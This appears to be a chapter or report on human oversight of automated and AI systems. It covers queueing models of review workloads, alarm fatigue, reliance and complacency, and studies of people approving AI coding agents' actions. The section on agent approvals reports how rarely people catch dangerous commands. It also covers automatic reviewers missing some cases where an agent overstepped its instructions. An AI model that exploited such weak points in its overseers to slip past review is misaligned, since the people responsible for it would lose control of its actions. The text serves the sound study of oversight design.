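Feedback has a large effect on how people respond to rarity. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling participants after every display whether they were right was associated with a much larger rise in the cut-off. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments without feedback found no reliable shift, including one on road hazards and one on diseased blood cells. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widened a category as its members became rarer. A caseworker who seldom sees a wrong income figure might likewise start objecting to harmless rounding.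 Laboratory results with constant feedback therefore probably overstate how far her cut-off will rise.

A caseworker's own decisions are a poor substitute for feedback. With a sensitivity of 1.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, she objects to 14 or 15 of her 250 proposals a day. If she assumes that her objections are correct, she will think the AI system is wrong almost 6% of the time, about three times the true rate. Appeals would give her some information, but claimants are more likely to appeal when they receive too little than when they receive too much.

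Recent experiments suggest that overseers are poor judges of their own success. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with basic or better Python skills complete six tasks each with an AI coding agent. Two of the six solutions had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. A manager would therefore learn little about whether checking works by asking caseworkers how confident they are.

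The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. This is compatible with the finding that feedback makes people miss more rare targets. People in those searches learn from feedback that targets are rare, whereas two-thirds of the tasks here contained a silent or visible defect, so participants learned that the agent was often wrong. Practice may also have helped, and the higher success rate alone is not enough to tell whether participants became more suspicious or better at finding defects.

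The effect of seeing the agent fail seems to have worn off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, a caseworker's cut-off depends partly on what happened in the last few files, and the formula's single fixed value is a simplification.

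Overseers may also fail to notice that a system's error rate has changed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students. The experimenters told participants that an AI system classified heart sounds with 96% accuracy, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked about changes in the system.

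In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still gave the right answer 58% of the time, so they caught many individual errors without recognising the pattern. In the first block they were right 81% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every recommendation, which shows how much false alarms can reduce accuracy when the system is mostly right. Half the participants also classified each recording before they saw the recommendation. Their accuracy on this first attempt did not decline significantly, but their confidence did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI system's stated accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

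The errors in these experiments were much more common than one in 50. The same is true of *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, in which 639 participants caught 54% of 12 errors planted in AI-assisted writing. None of these catch rates can be used as an estimate for the office. The visual search experiments used rarer targets, but participants looked for a known shape without advice from a machine.

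Assuming a single sensitivity for all errors is also a simplification. In the programming experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. If some of the office's wrong decisions depend on a document that the caseworker cannot open, lowering the cut-off will catch them only by chance, and a fraud ring would look for those cases.

The office cannot calculate sensitivity either until it knows which decisions were wrong. Rechecking the overturned decisions would identify the hits and false alarms, but the misses are among the approvals. With 44% caught, 11 wrong decisions remain among about 940 approved ones. A senior colleague who rechecked 100 approvals would find about one on average, and would have about a 30% chance of finding none. Planting known errors among the files, as airports do with baggage images, would give the office more misses to count.

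## Modelling workload and alarm queues

So far, each caseworker in the invented benefits office has spent 90 seconds on every file, however many were waiting. Real people tend to hurry when work piles up. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets an analyst predict the backlog from how fast files arrive, how long each one takes and how many people are working.

### Utilisation and waiting time

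Utilisation is the share of working time that staff spend on cases:

ρ = λ / (kμ)

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the number one person can finish per hour, and k is now the number of staff. The office receives 1,000 proposals in seven hours, or about 143 an hour. At 90 seconds per proposal, one caseworker can finish 40 an hour and four can finish 160. Utilisation is therefore 143/160, or 89%.

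If a proposal arrived exactly every 25.2 seconds and every check took exactly 90 seconds, no proposal would wait, because one of the four caseworkers would always be free. Queues form because proposals arrive in bunches and some checks run long. A quiet half-hour doesn't make up for a busy one, since caseworkers can't check proposals before they arrive.

The simplest model with this variation is the M/M/k queue. The first M means that cases arrive at random, independently of each other. The second means that checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long. The k people take cases in order of arrival. The formula is:

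Average wait = P / (kμ − λ)

P is the probability that all k people are busy when a case arrives. With a = λ/μ, it is:

P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)! + B), where B = (aᵏ/k!) / (1 − ρ)

In the office, a is 3.57 and P is 0.77, so the average wait is 0.77/(160 − 143) hours, or about 2.7 minutes. The table shows what happens when the workload or the staff changes:

| Proposals a day | Caseworkers | Utilisation | Average wait |
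|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4 | 71% | 36 seconds |
| 900 | 4 | 80% | 1.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 | 89% | 2.7 minutes |
| 1,100 | 4 | 98% | 20 minutes |
| 1,100 | 5 | 79% | 44 seconds |

Increasing the load from 900 to 1,000 proposals a day adds a minute and a half to the wait. The next 100 add more than 17 minutes, because they reduce the spare capacity, kμ − λ, from 17 files an hour to three. At 1,120 proposals a day there is no spare capacity, and the queue grows for as long as proposals keep arriving at that rate.

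The 20-minute wait is a long-run average, which an alarm station that never closes would eventually reach. An office that clears its queue every evening would have an average wait well below 20 minutes, because one day is too short to reach the long-run average.

The 2.7 minutes is too optimistic for a different reason. It depends on all four caseworkers being at their desks for the full seven hours. If each of them spends 45 minutes on breaks and telephone calls, they have 25 hours left between them, which is exactly what 1,000 checks require, so their real utilisation is 100%. The 11% of their time that looks spare at 89% utilisation is already taken up by those breaks and calls.

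Checking times need not be exponential. The M/G/k queue allows any distribution (the G stands for "general"), and a common approximation for it is:

Average wait ≈ (1 + C²)/2 × the M/M/k wait

C is the coefficient of variation of the checking time, its standard deviation divided by its mean. If checking times are exponentially distributed, C is 1 and the wait is unchanged. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, C would be 0 and the wait would halve. Suppose 95% of files take one minute and 5% take eleven, because the caseworker has to telephone the claimant. The average is still 90 seconds, but the wait rises to 4.2 minutes.

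In the M/M/k model, the share of cases that wait longer than a time t is P × e^(−(kμ − λ)t). With 1,000 proposals a day, 4% wait more than ten minutes. With 1,100, the long-run share is 60%. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a benefit payment, but a guard who looks at an alarm ten minutes late has usually, in effect, missed it.

### Why staff shorten their checks

A plain queue model treats the checking time as fixed, but the caseworkers can change it. With 1,100 proposals a day, shortening each check from 90 seconds to 82 would cut the average wait from 20 minutes to 2.5. Few other things they could do would shorten the wait as much.

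Caseworkers will probably save the eight seconds by shortening the comparison with the documents, which takes 60 seconds to do properly. A 90-second check leaves 35 seconds for the comparison, and an 82-second check leaves 27. Suppose the share of wrong decisions caught equals the share of the comparison done. At 90 seconds, the caseworkers catch 12 of the day's 20 wrong decisions and miss eight. With 10% more proposals, there are 22 wrong decisions, and at 82 seconds the caseworkers catch ten and miss 12. They therefore miss 50% more errors, while the manager's screen shows a slightly shorter waiting time.

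That rule is invented, and an analyst modelling a real office should replace it with measurements. The analyst can use the software's records to measure how checking time changes with the number of files waiting. Seeded errors, which are known wrong cases placed among the real ones, can be used to measure how the catch rate changes with checking time. Both relationships can then replace the constant 90 seconds in the model.

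A growing backlog may affect how people review computer code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog and habit are the likeliest explanation. But their times include the wait before anyone opened the code, so they cannot tell how long people spent reading it. They also didn't measure the code's quality, so approvals may have risen because the agents improved.

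### The Sandia alarm study

When a fence sensor at a guarded site raises an alarm, a guard in the alarm station looks at the camera picture and sends a response force if someone is breaking in. Standard assessments of such sites assume that the guard is free to look as soon as the alarm sounds. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) instead modelled the alarms as a queue in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms*. Most alarms in the queue are false alarms, which no event set off, or nuisance alarms, which a harmless event such as a passing animal set off.

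The measure of security is the probability of interruption, meaning the chance that the response force reaches the intruder before the intruder reaches the target. The intruder knows the site's defences and takes the route where this probability is lowest. Fences slow the intruder down, but this delay helps only after the guard has recognised the alarm as real, so any time the alarm spends in the queue reduces the useful delay.

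The guard's time for each alarm has three parts:

Time per alarm = assessment time + switching time + trust delay

Assessment takes 45 seconds, and switching from other work takes one second. The trust delay represents the hesitation of a guard who has seen too many pointless alarms. It is zero up to 960 alarms a day, 10 seconds up to 1,920, and 20 seconds above that. Bandlow and colleagues used the sum of these times as the service time in an M/G/k queue, with a coefficient of variation of 0.1, and tried one to five guards.

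The imaginary site was 400 metres square, with the target in the middle, three fences and 272 sensors. The response force needed 70 seconds on average. A sensor that detected 30% of intrusions raised about one alarm a day, and one that detected 90% raised about ten, so the site produced between 272 and 2,720 alarms a day.

With three or more guards, better detection always raised the probability of interruption, and the trust delay made no difference. The best design reached a probability of 0.9992 with three guards. With one guard, the probability fell as soon as the first trust delay began, and it dropped to zero at the highest alarm rates because the guard could no longer clear the queue. Two guards coped with higher alarm rates than one, but with the trust delay included, their probability also fell steeply at the highest sensor setting.

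A small delay in handling each alarm can greatly increase the average wait. If one guard receives 1,500 alarms a day and spends 46 seconds on each, the guard is busy 80% of the time and an alarm waits about a minute and a half on average. Adding the 10-second trust delay to each alarm raises these figures to 97% and more than 16 minutes.

Bandlow and colleagues state that all their inputs about the guards were notional. They had no data on guards, and the published experiments on trust and response time used tasks unlike a guard's. They got the threshold of 1,920 alarms by dividing the seconds in a day by 45, then halved it to get 960. The study therefore can't be used to decide how many guards a site should hire, but it shows that an assessment which leaves out the queue can make a site look safer than it is. That conclusion follows from the arithmetic of queues alone.

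The model is also simpler than a real alarm station. It assumes that alarms are independent, but wind and rain can set off many sensors at once and produce a much longer queue than expected from the daily average. It also assumes that guards take alarms in order, though a real guard might look at the most suspicious one first. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that guards silence alarms without looking, a behaviour Bandlow and colleagues planned to add.

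### How more sensitive sensors can make a site less secure

In the notional figures, tripling a sensor's detection rate from 30% to 90% also gives the guards ten times as many alarms. The site benefits while the guards have time to spare, but once they are nearly always busy, the harm from the longer alarm queue outweighs the benefit of better detection. An intruder who understands this could wait for a windy night, when false alarms would keep the guards busy.

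Bandlow and colleagues also compared two designs with two fences each. One had 324 sensors and cost $115 million over ten years with five guards. The other had 184 sensors, with a gap around the fences to avoid nuisance alarms, and cost $67 million with three guards. Their target for the probability of interruption was 0.8. If guards always judged the camera picture correctly, the 184-sensor design met the target with only two guards. If guards were right 60% of the time, that design never met the target, and the best choice was 324 sensors with four guards for $105 million. The choice of hardware therefore depended on the guards' accuracy, and there was very little data on that.

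The alarm software can lengthen the queue too. Speed and colleagues watched the developer of a guard's console use it under the site's rules, which required the guard to acknowledge every alarm. Acknowledging an alarm meant recording its cause through a series of menus and tick boxes, and when several alarms came in quick succession, even the developer could not keep up. The guards they interviewed needed to see the pattern of alarms over time to decide whether the site was under attack. Wind produces alarms scattered at random, an animal leaves a wandering path, and an intruder's path leads towards the target. A console that showed this pattern could let a guard deal with 20 alarms as one event, which would shorten the queue without making any sensor less sensitive.

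### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its analysts have the same problem as the guards, on a much larger scale. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention or speed after repeated alerts that turn out not to matter.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked analysts what they thought of the alarms their tools produced. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in the title is not a measured average. They concluded that alarms analysts could interpret would reduce "alarm burnout" and help analysts make better decisions, which is a different remedy from reducing the number of alarms.

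*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 million network alerts over four years, or about 79,000 a day, at the centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users. Looking at every alert for 45 seconds would take 41 analysts working around the clock, so software has to discard or group most alerts before a person sees any. In slides on the study, Yang (2024) lists 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. The share of alerts that matter is clearly very small, but dividing one count by the other would not give it, because one attack can set off many alerts and the counts cover different periods.

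In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a genuine security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. An unexplained decision is hard for a colleague to check and hard for a new analyst to learn from. The 83% is unsuitable as a catch rate in a model, because overall accuracy depends on how many of the alarms shown indicated genuine problems, and a small group at one centre gives only a rough figure.

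### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that stops to ask permission puts its user in the position of a single guard. Unlike the guard's alarm queue, the queue of requests cannot grow without limit, because the agent sends no more while it waits for an answer. The agent sits idle instead, and the user, who wants the job finished, bears all the consequences of the delay.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. A user who read each request for thirty seconds would need six hours to get through them, while one who clicked "approve" after two seconds would need 24 minutes.

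Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, and contrasts it with how users respond to the agent's plans, 39% of which they reject.

A high approval share does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If users should refuse one request in 100, a user who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second AI agent that decides on requests in the user's place, approved about 99% of real requests but refused 90% of test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The contrast with plans is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a user may reject a sensible plan just to change a detail.

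To test whether people read the prompts, a research vendor working for Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That catch rate is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, though it may be lower than in ordinary work because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, which an analyst would need to know to distinguish low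 sensitivity from a high cut-off. The company was also making the case for its automatic reviewer, so an independent replication would be useful.

Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. An office therefore cannot assume that a person who checks an agent's results carefully will check its requests carefully too. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot show whether developers learned of these problems before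 or after they began approving actions this way.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on time pressure as well as on trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. If a tool learned from a tired user's approvals to stop asking, it would still not ask after the user had rested.

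More time would not help users judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and lists problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

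The larger group, 80 reports, involved users who had switched the prompts off. Anthropic's figures suggest this is common. A quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent begin with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A model that includes only the prompts people answer would miss the actions the agent takes without asking. But people who switch off prompts don't always stop watching. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often.

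An automatic reviewer shortens the queue by reducing arrivals. In OpenAI's count, 713 of the 720 requests went ahead, the agent found a safer route for four of the seven refused, and three reached the user. Someone with three requests to read can spend several minutes on each. However, the user never sees the dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer let through 17% of them. Anthropic concedes that handing approval to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for a user who reads every prompt carefully.

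## Predicting how far people rely on the machine

Even people with plenty of time may approve a machine's output without checking it, because the machine is usually right. A designer who wants to predict which errors a human check will catch therefore has to estimate how much operators rely on the machine, and whether they rely on it in the right cases.

### Too much use and too little

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker misuses the AI system if she approves a wrong proposal for a claim she would have got right on her own. It is disuse if she recalculates every claim by hand and makes more mistakes than the AI system does.

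Misuse can take the form of complacency, which is watching a machine less closely than its reliability justifies, or automation bias, which is following its advice instead of checking the evidence. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link each to a different machine error. Complacency does harm when the machine fails to give advice it should have given, and automation bias does harm when the advice is wrong.

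Automation bias can occur without overreliance. A caseworker who approves all 250 of her files unread shows automation bias on every one, but she overrelies only on the few where her own judgement would have done better.

An operator may also trust a machine's silence and distrust its warnings, or the reverse. Suppose the office buys a program that marks proposals that may be wrong. Compliance means acting when the machine gives a warning, for example by rechecking a marked file. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses "reliance" in a narrow sense, to mean staying passive when the machine gives no warning, for example by approving unmarked files after a glance.

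False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because a caseworker who finds nothing wrong with most marked files will start to ignore the marks. A caseworker who finds an error in an unmarked file will start checking other unmarked files, so misses mainly reduce reliance. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while an aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. If the supplier adjusts the program to catch more errors and it produces many more false alarms, caseworkers may start ignoring marked files and also checking unmarked ones.

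### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. The automated task usually carries on if ignored, while the manual ones stop, so the operator attends to the manual ones. The operator then stops looking at the evidence from the automated task, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator learns that checking is unnecessary and misses the machine's mistake when it finally makes one.

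Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the best-known early evidence in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They noticed 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the engine display noticed nearly all the faults the system missed.

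Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event and when it gives wrong advice. Eighty students monitored simulated flight instruments, some with the aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had told them those instruments were always right.

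The 1993 experiment tested students in short simulator sessions, so their catch rate can't be applied to trained caseworkers. But the office's AI system gets 98% of its proposals right every day, and this kind of constant reliability made the volunteers stop looking for errors.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A sensible operator seldom looks at a machine that hardly ever fails, and so will miss some faults. Before calling an operator complacent, the analyst has to work out how often the operator ought to look. This is easier in the office than in a cockpit, because the caseworker is supposed to compare every proposal with the documents, and the software records whether she opened them.

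### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was driving itself through Tempe at night when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The test driver's job was to take over if the automation failed, which made her an overseer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the final seconds:

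| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detect the woman. The software keeps changing its classification of her and never correctly predicts her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an emergency but holds back hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because it worried about false alarms |
| About 1 second | The driver looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | A warning sounds |
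| 0.02 seconds | The driver takes the steering wheel |

No driver could have complied with a warning that came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was safe only if the driver kept watching the road while the automation was silent.

The driver broke Uber's rules by looking at her phone, so her inattention was also a violation. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

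Uber had designed a job in which drivers were likely to get distracted and nothing would make up for it. The autumn before, it had removed the second employee from its test cars. It had video of its drivers but rarely watched it. It also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with those systems active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

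A more disciplined driver would have put the phone away but would still have faced hours of uneventful driving alone. The 1993 experiment was enough to predict that some drivers in that job would stop watching. Uber could not have learned how many from the experiment, but it could have found out from its own video.

### Pairing a person with a detector

Even a careful, rational overseer can add little if the machine has much better information, because they should nearly always do what it recommends. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate how much of the outcome such an overseer determines. They treat the person and the machine as two detectors examining the same case and use the signal detection formulas for both.

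Take the program that marks suspect proposals. Suppose its sensitivity is 3, the caseworkers' is 1.5, and a miss costs 49 times as much as a wrong objection. These figures are all invented. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the program's error rates.** With a base rate of 2% and these costs, its best cut-off is half its sensitivity, or 1.5. It therefore marks 93.3% of wrong proposals and 6.7% of right ones.
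2. **Update the odds.** Before the program runs, the odds that a proposal is wrong are 1 to 49. A mark multiplies them by 93.3/6.7, or 14, and the absence of a mark divides them by 14. A marked proposal has a 22% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one about 0.15%.
3. **Move the caseworker's cut-off.** Her best cut-off without the program is 0.75. It becomes 0.75 − ln(14)/1.5, or −1.01, for marked files, and 0.75 + ln(14)/1.5, or 2.51, for unmarked ones.
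4. **Calculate her decisions.** She now overturns 88% of marked proposals and 0.6% of unmarked ones.

Her share of the outcome is:

Share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the final decision and Y is the program's mark. H(X) measures how unpredictable the decisions are, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain once the marks are known. The caseworker's share is H(X|Y) divided by H(X), which is 0 if she always follows the marks and 1 if her decisions have nothing to do with them. Here H(X) is 0.40 and H(X|Y) is 0.096, so her share is 24%.

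| Who decides | Wrong decisions caught, of 20 | Right decisions overturned, of 980 | Caseworkers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 15.5 | 222 | 100% |
| Program alone | 18.7 | 65 | 0% |
| Caseworkers who make the best use of the program | 18.8 | 61 | 24% |
| Caseworkers who move their cut-off half as far as they should | 18.3 | 83 | 74% |

Caseworkers who use the program perfectly catch about one more wrong decision every ten days than the program alone, and save about five more right ones a day. This takes them a combined 25 hours a day. Caseworkers who give the program half the weight they should do worse than the program alone, even though their share rises to 74%.

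The share is therefore a poor measure of good oversight. A caseworker who ignored the marks and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. A low share is more informative, because it shows a manager that the person named in the record had little to do with the decision. In Douer and Meyer's example, where a fifth of the cases are targets, the share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive.

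Laboratory participants made much the same mistake as the caseworkers in the table's last row. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors and reject defective items, which were longer on average than intact ones. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified each item. Students with a sensitivity of 1, helped by a system with a sensitivity of 2.3, reached a joint sensitivity of only 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the light. The gap between their two cut-offs was 2.0 when it should have been 3.9, and their share was 46% when it should have been 12%. Students who were better than the system had a share of 85%, close to the correct 87%.

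The students learned after every item whether they had been right, and 40% of the items were defective. Caseworkers lack these advantages, and without that feedback they would find it harder to learn how much weight to give the program.

The model also assumes that the person and the machine have independent evidence. If the program and the caseworker both misread the same faint scan, she adds even less than the table shows. She adds more if she telephones the claimant, because the program has no access to that conversation. She also adds more when her sensitivity equals the program's. If the program's sensitivity were only 1.5, each alone would catch 15.5 wrong decisions and overturn 222 right ones, but together they would catch 16.7 and overturn 161.

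Part of the loss occurs because the program reduces its evidence to a mark. If it showed how strong the evidence was against each proposal, the highest possible joint sensitivity would be √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.35. The pair would then catch 19.1 wrong decisions and overturn 46 right ones.

A rational person also relies less on a much better machine if its designers weighed the two kinds of mistake very differently from how the person does. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the person's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when their decision criterion and the designers' differ more than tenfold.

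Designers should be cautious about using the model alone, because it assigns the same share to a person who must authorise every action as to one who can only stop it. This result follows from leaving out time and effort, but the two arrangements differ greatly when the overseer is tired or absent.

### Doctors, judges and programmers

Recent studies of AI advice find that the same people both underuse and overuse it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

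When a doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor switched in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the original answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Doctors therefore lost more correct answers through underuse (61 missed corrections) than through overuse (17 right answers abandoned). Judging from the counts, the assistant alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

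When the assistant was wrong, doctors kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they judged that a source supported the assistant's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where no source seemed to support it. The experimenters did not assign supportive sources at random, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. Even so, an office should not assume that a proposal is easier to check because it has citations.

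Some studies make overreliance look rare because they divide by all decisions, including those where the machine was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists made this error in 10% of the cases where they could have. The rate would be higher if the count left out cases that the pathologists also got wrong without help. The AI model's error rate was 2.3%, close to the 2% in the invented office, so this trial is more relevant to the office than experiments where the machine is often wrong.

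*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found less benefit from advice. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They reversed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those reversals replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Under time pressure, such errors were no more frequent, at about 7%, but seemed to be larger.

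Some public officials gain little from advice, whether it is good or bad. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of a risk score that a judge could use when setting bail. Showing the judge the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

The evidence from software points mostly to overuse. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left most of the silent defects in an agent's work unfixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) that suggest why. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they miss errors that don't show up in the plan or the tests.

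*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI system and to lose when the AI system was better. In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational pair never does worse than its better member, so the losses suggest that people combined the two sources of information badly.

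Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, but later medical trials mostly fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone. Another meta-analysis found that doctors with language models outperformed doctors without them on several measures, though the risk of publication bias was substantial.

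An analyst can use this evidence to choose what to measure at the office, but not to estimate the values. The useful rates are how often caseworkers accept wrong proposals in cases they would have decided correctly alone, and how often they overturn correct proposals. The doctors in Chanda's study committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas caseworkers see the proposal first, which may well make them less likely to depart from it.

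### Loss of skill

Reliance may also change people's abilities. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them.

Their best evidence concerns practised skill and comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Doctors need the same skill to notice growths that the AI misses. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

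People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%. The study covered one short session rather than years of work, but it supports the worry about caseworkers who have never decided a claim themselves.

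The evidence that AI damages critical thinking in general is much weaker. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who think less critically use AI more. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. We would expect less activity in people who hand over part of the work, and it doesn't mean they have lost the ability to do that work.

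Mitchell and colleagues also count fading attention as degradation. The lower refusal rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session may be an example. But tiredness goes away with rest, while a lost skill may take months to rebuild. Treating the two as one effect makes the evidence for permanent harm look stronger than it is.

Other parts of the claim rest on analogy. Endsley and Kiris (1995), whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that people took longer to make decisions after an automated navigation adviser failed, and understood the situation less well. Users of AI agents also watch a process they do not carry out, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect, but its size could be quite different for an agent whose work stays on the screen for review.

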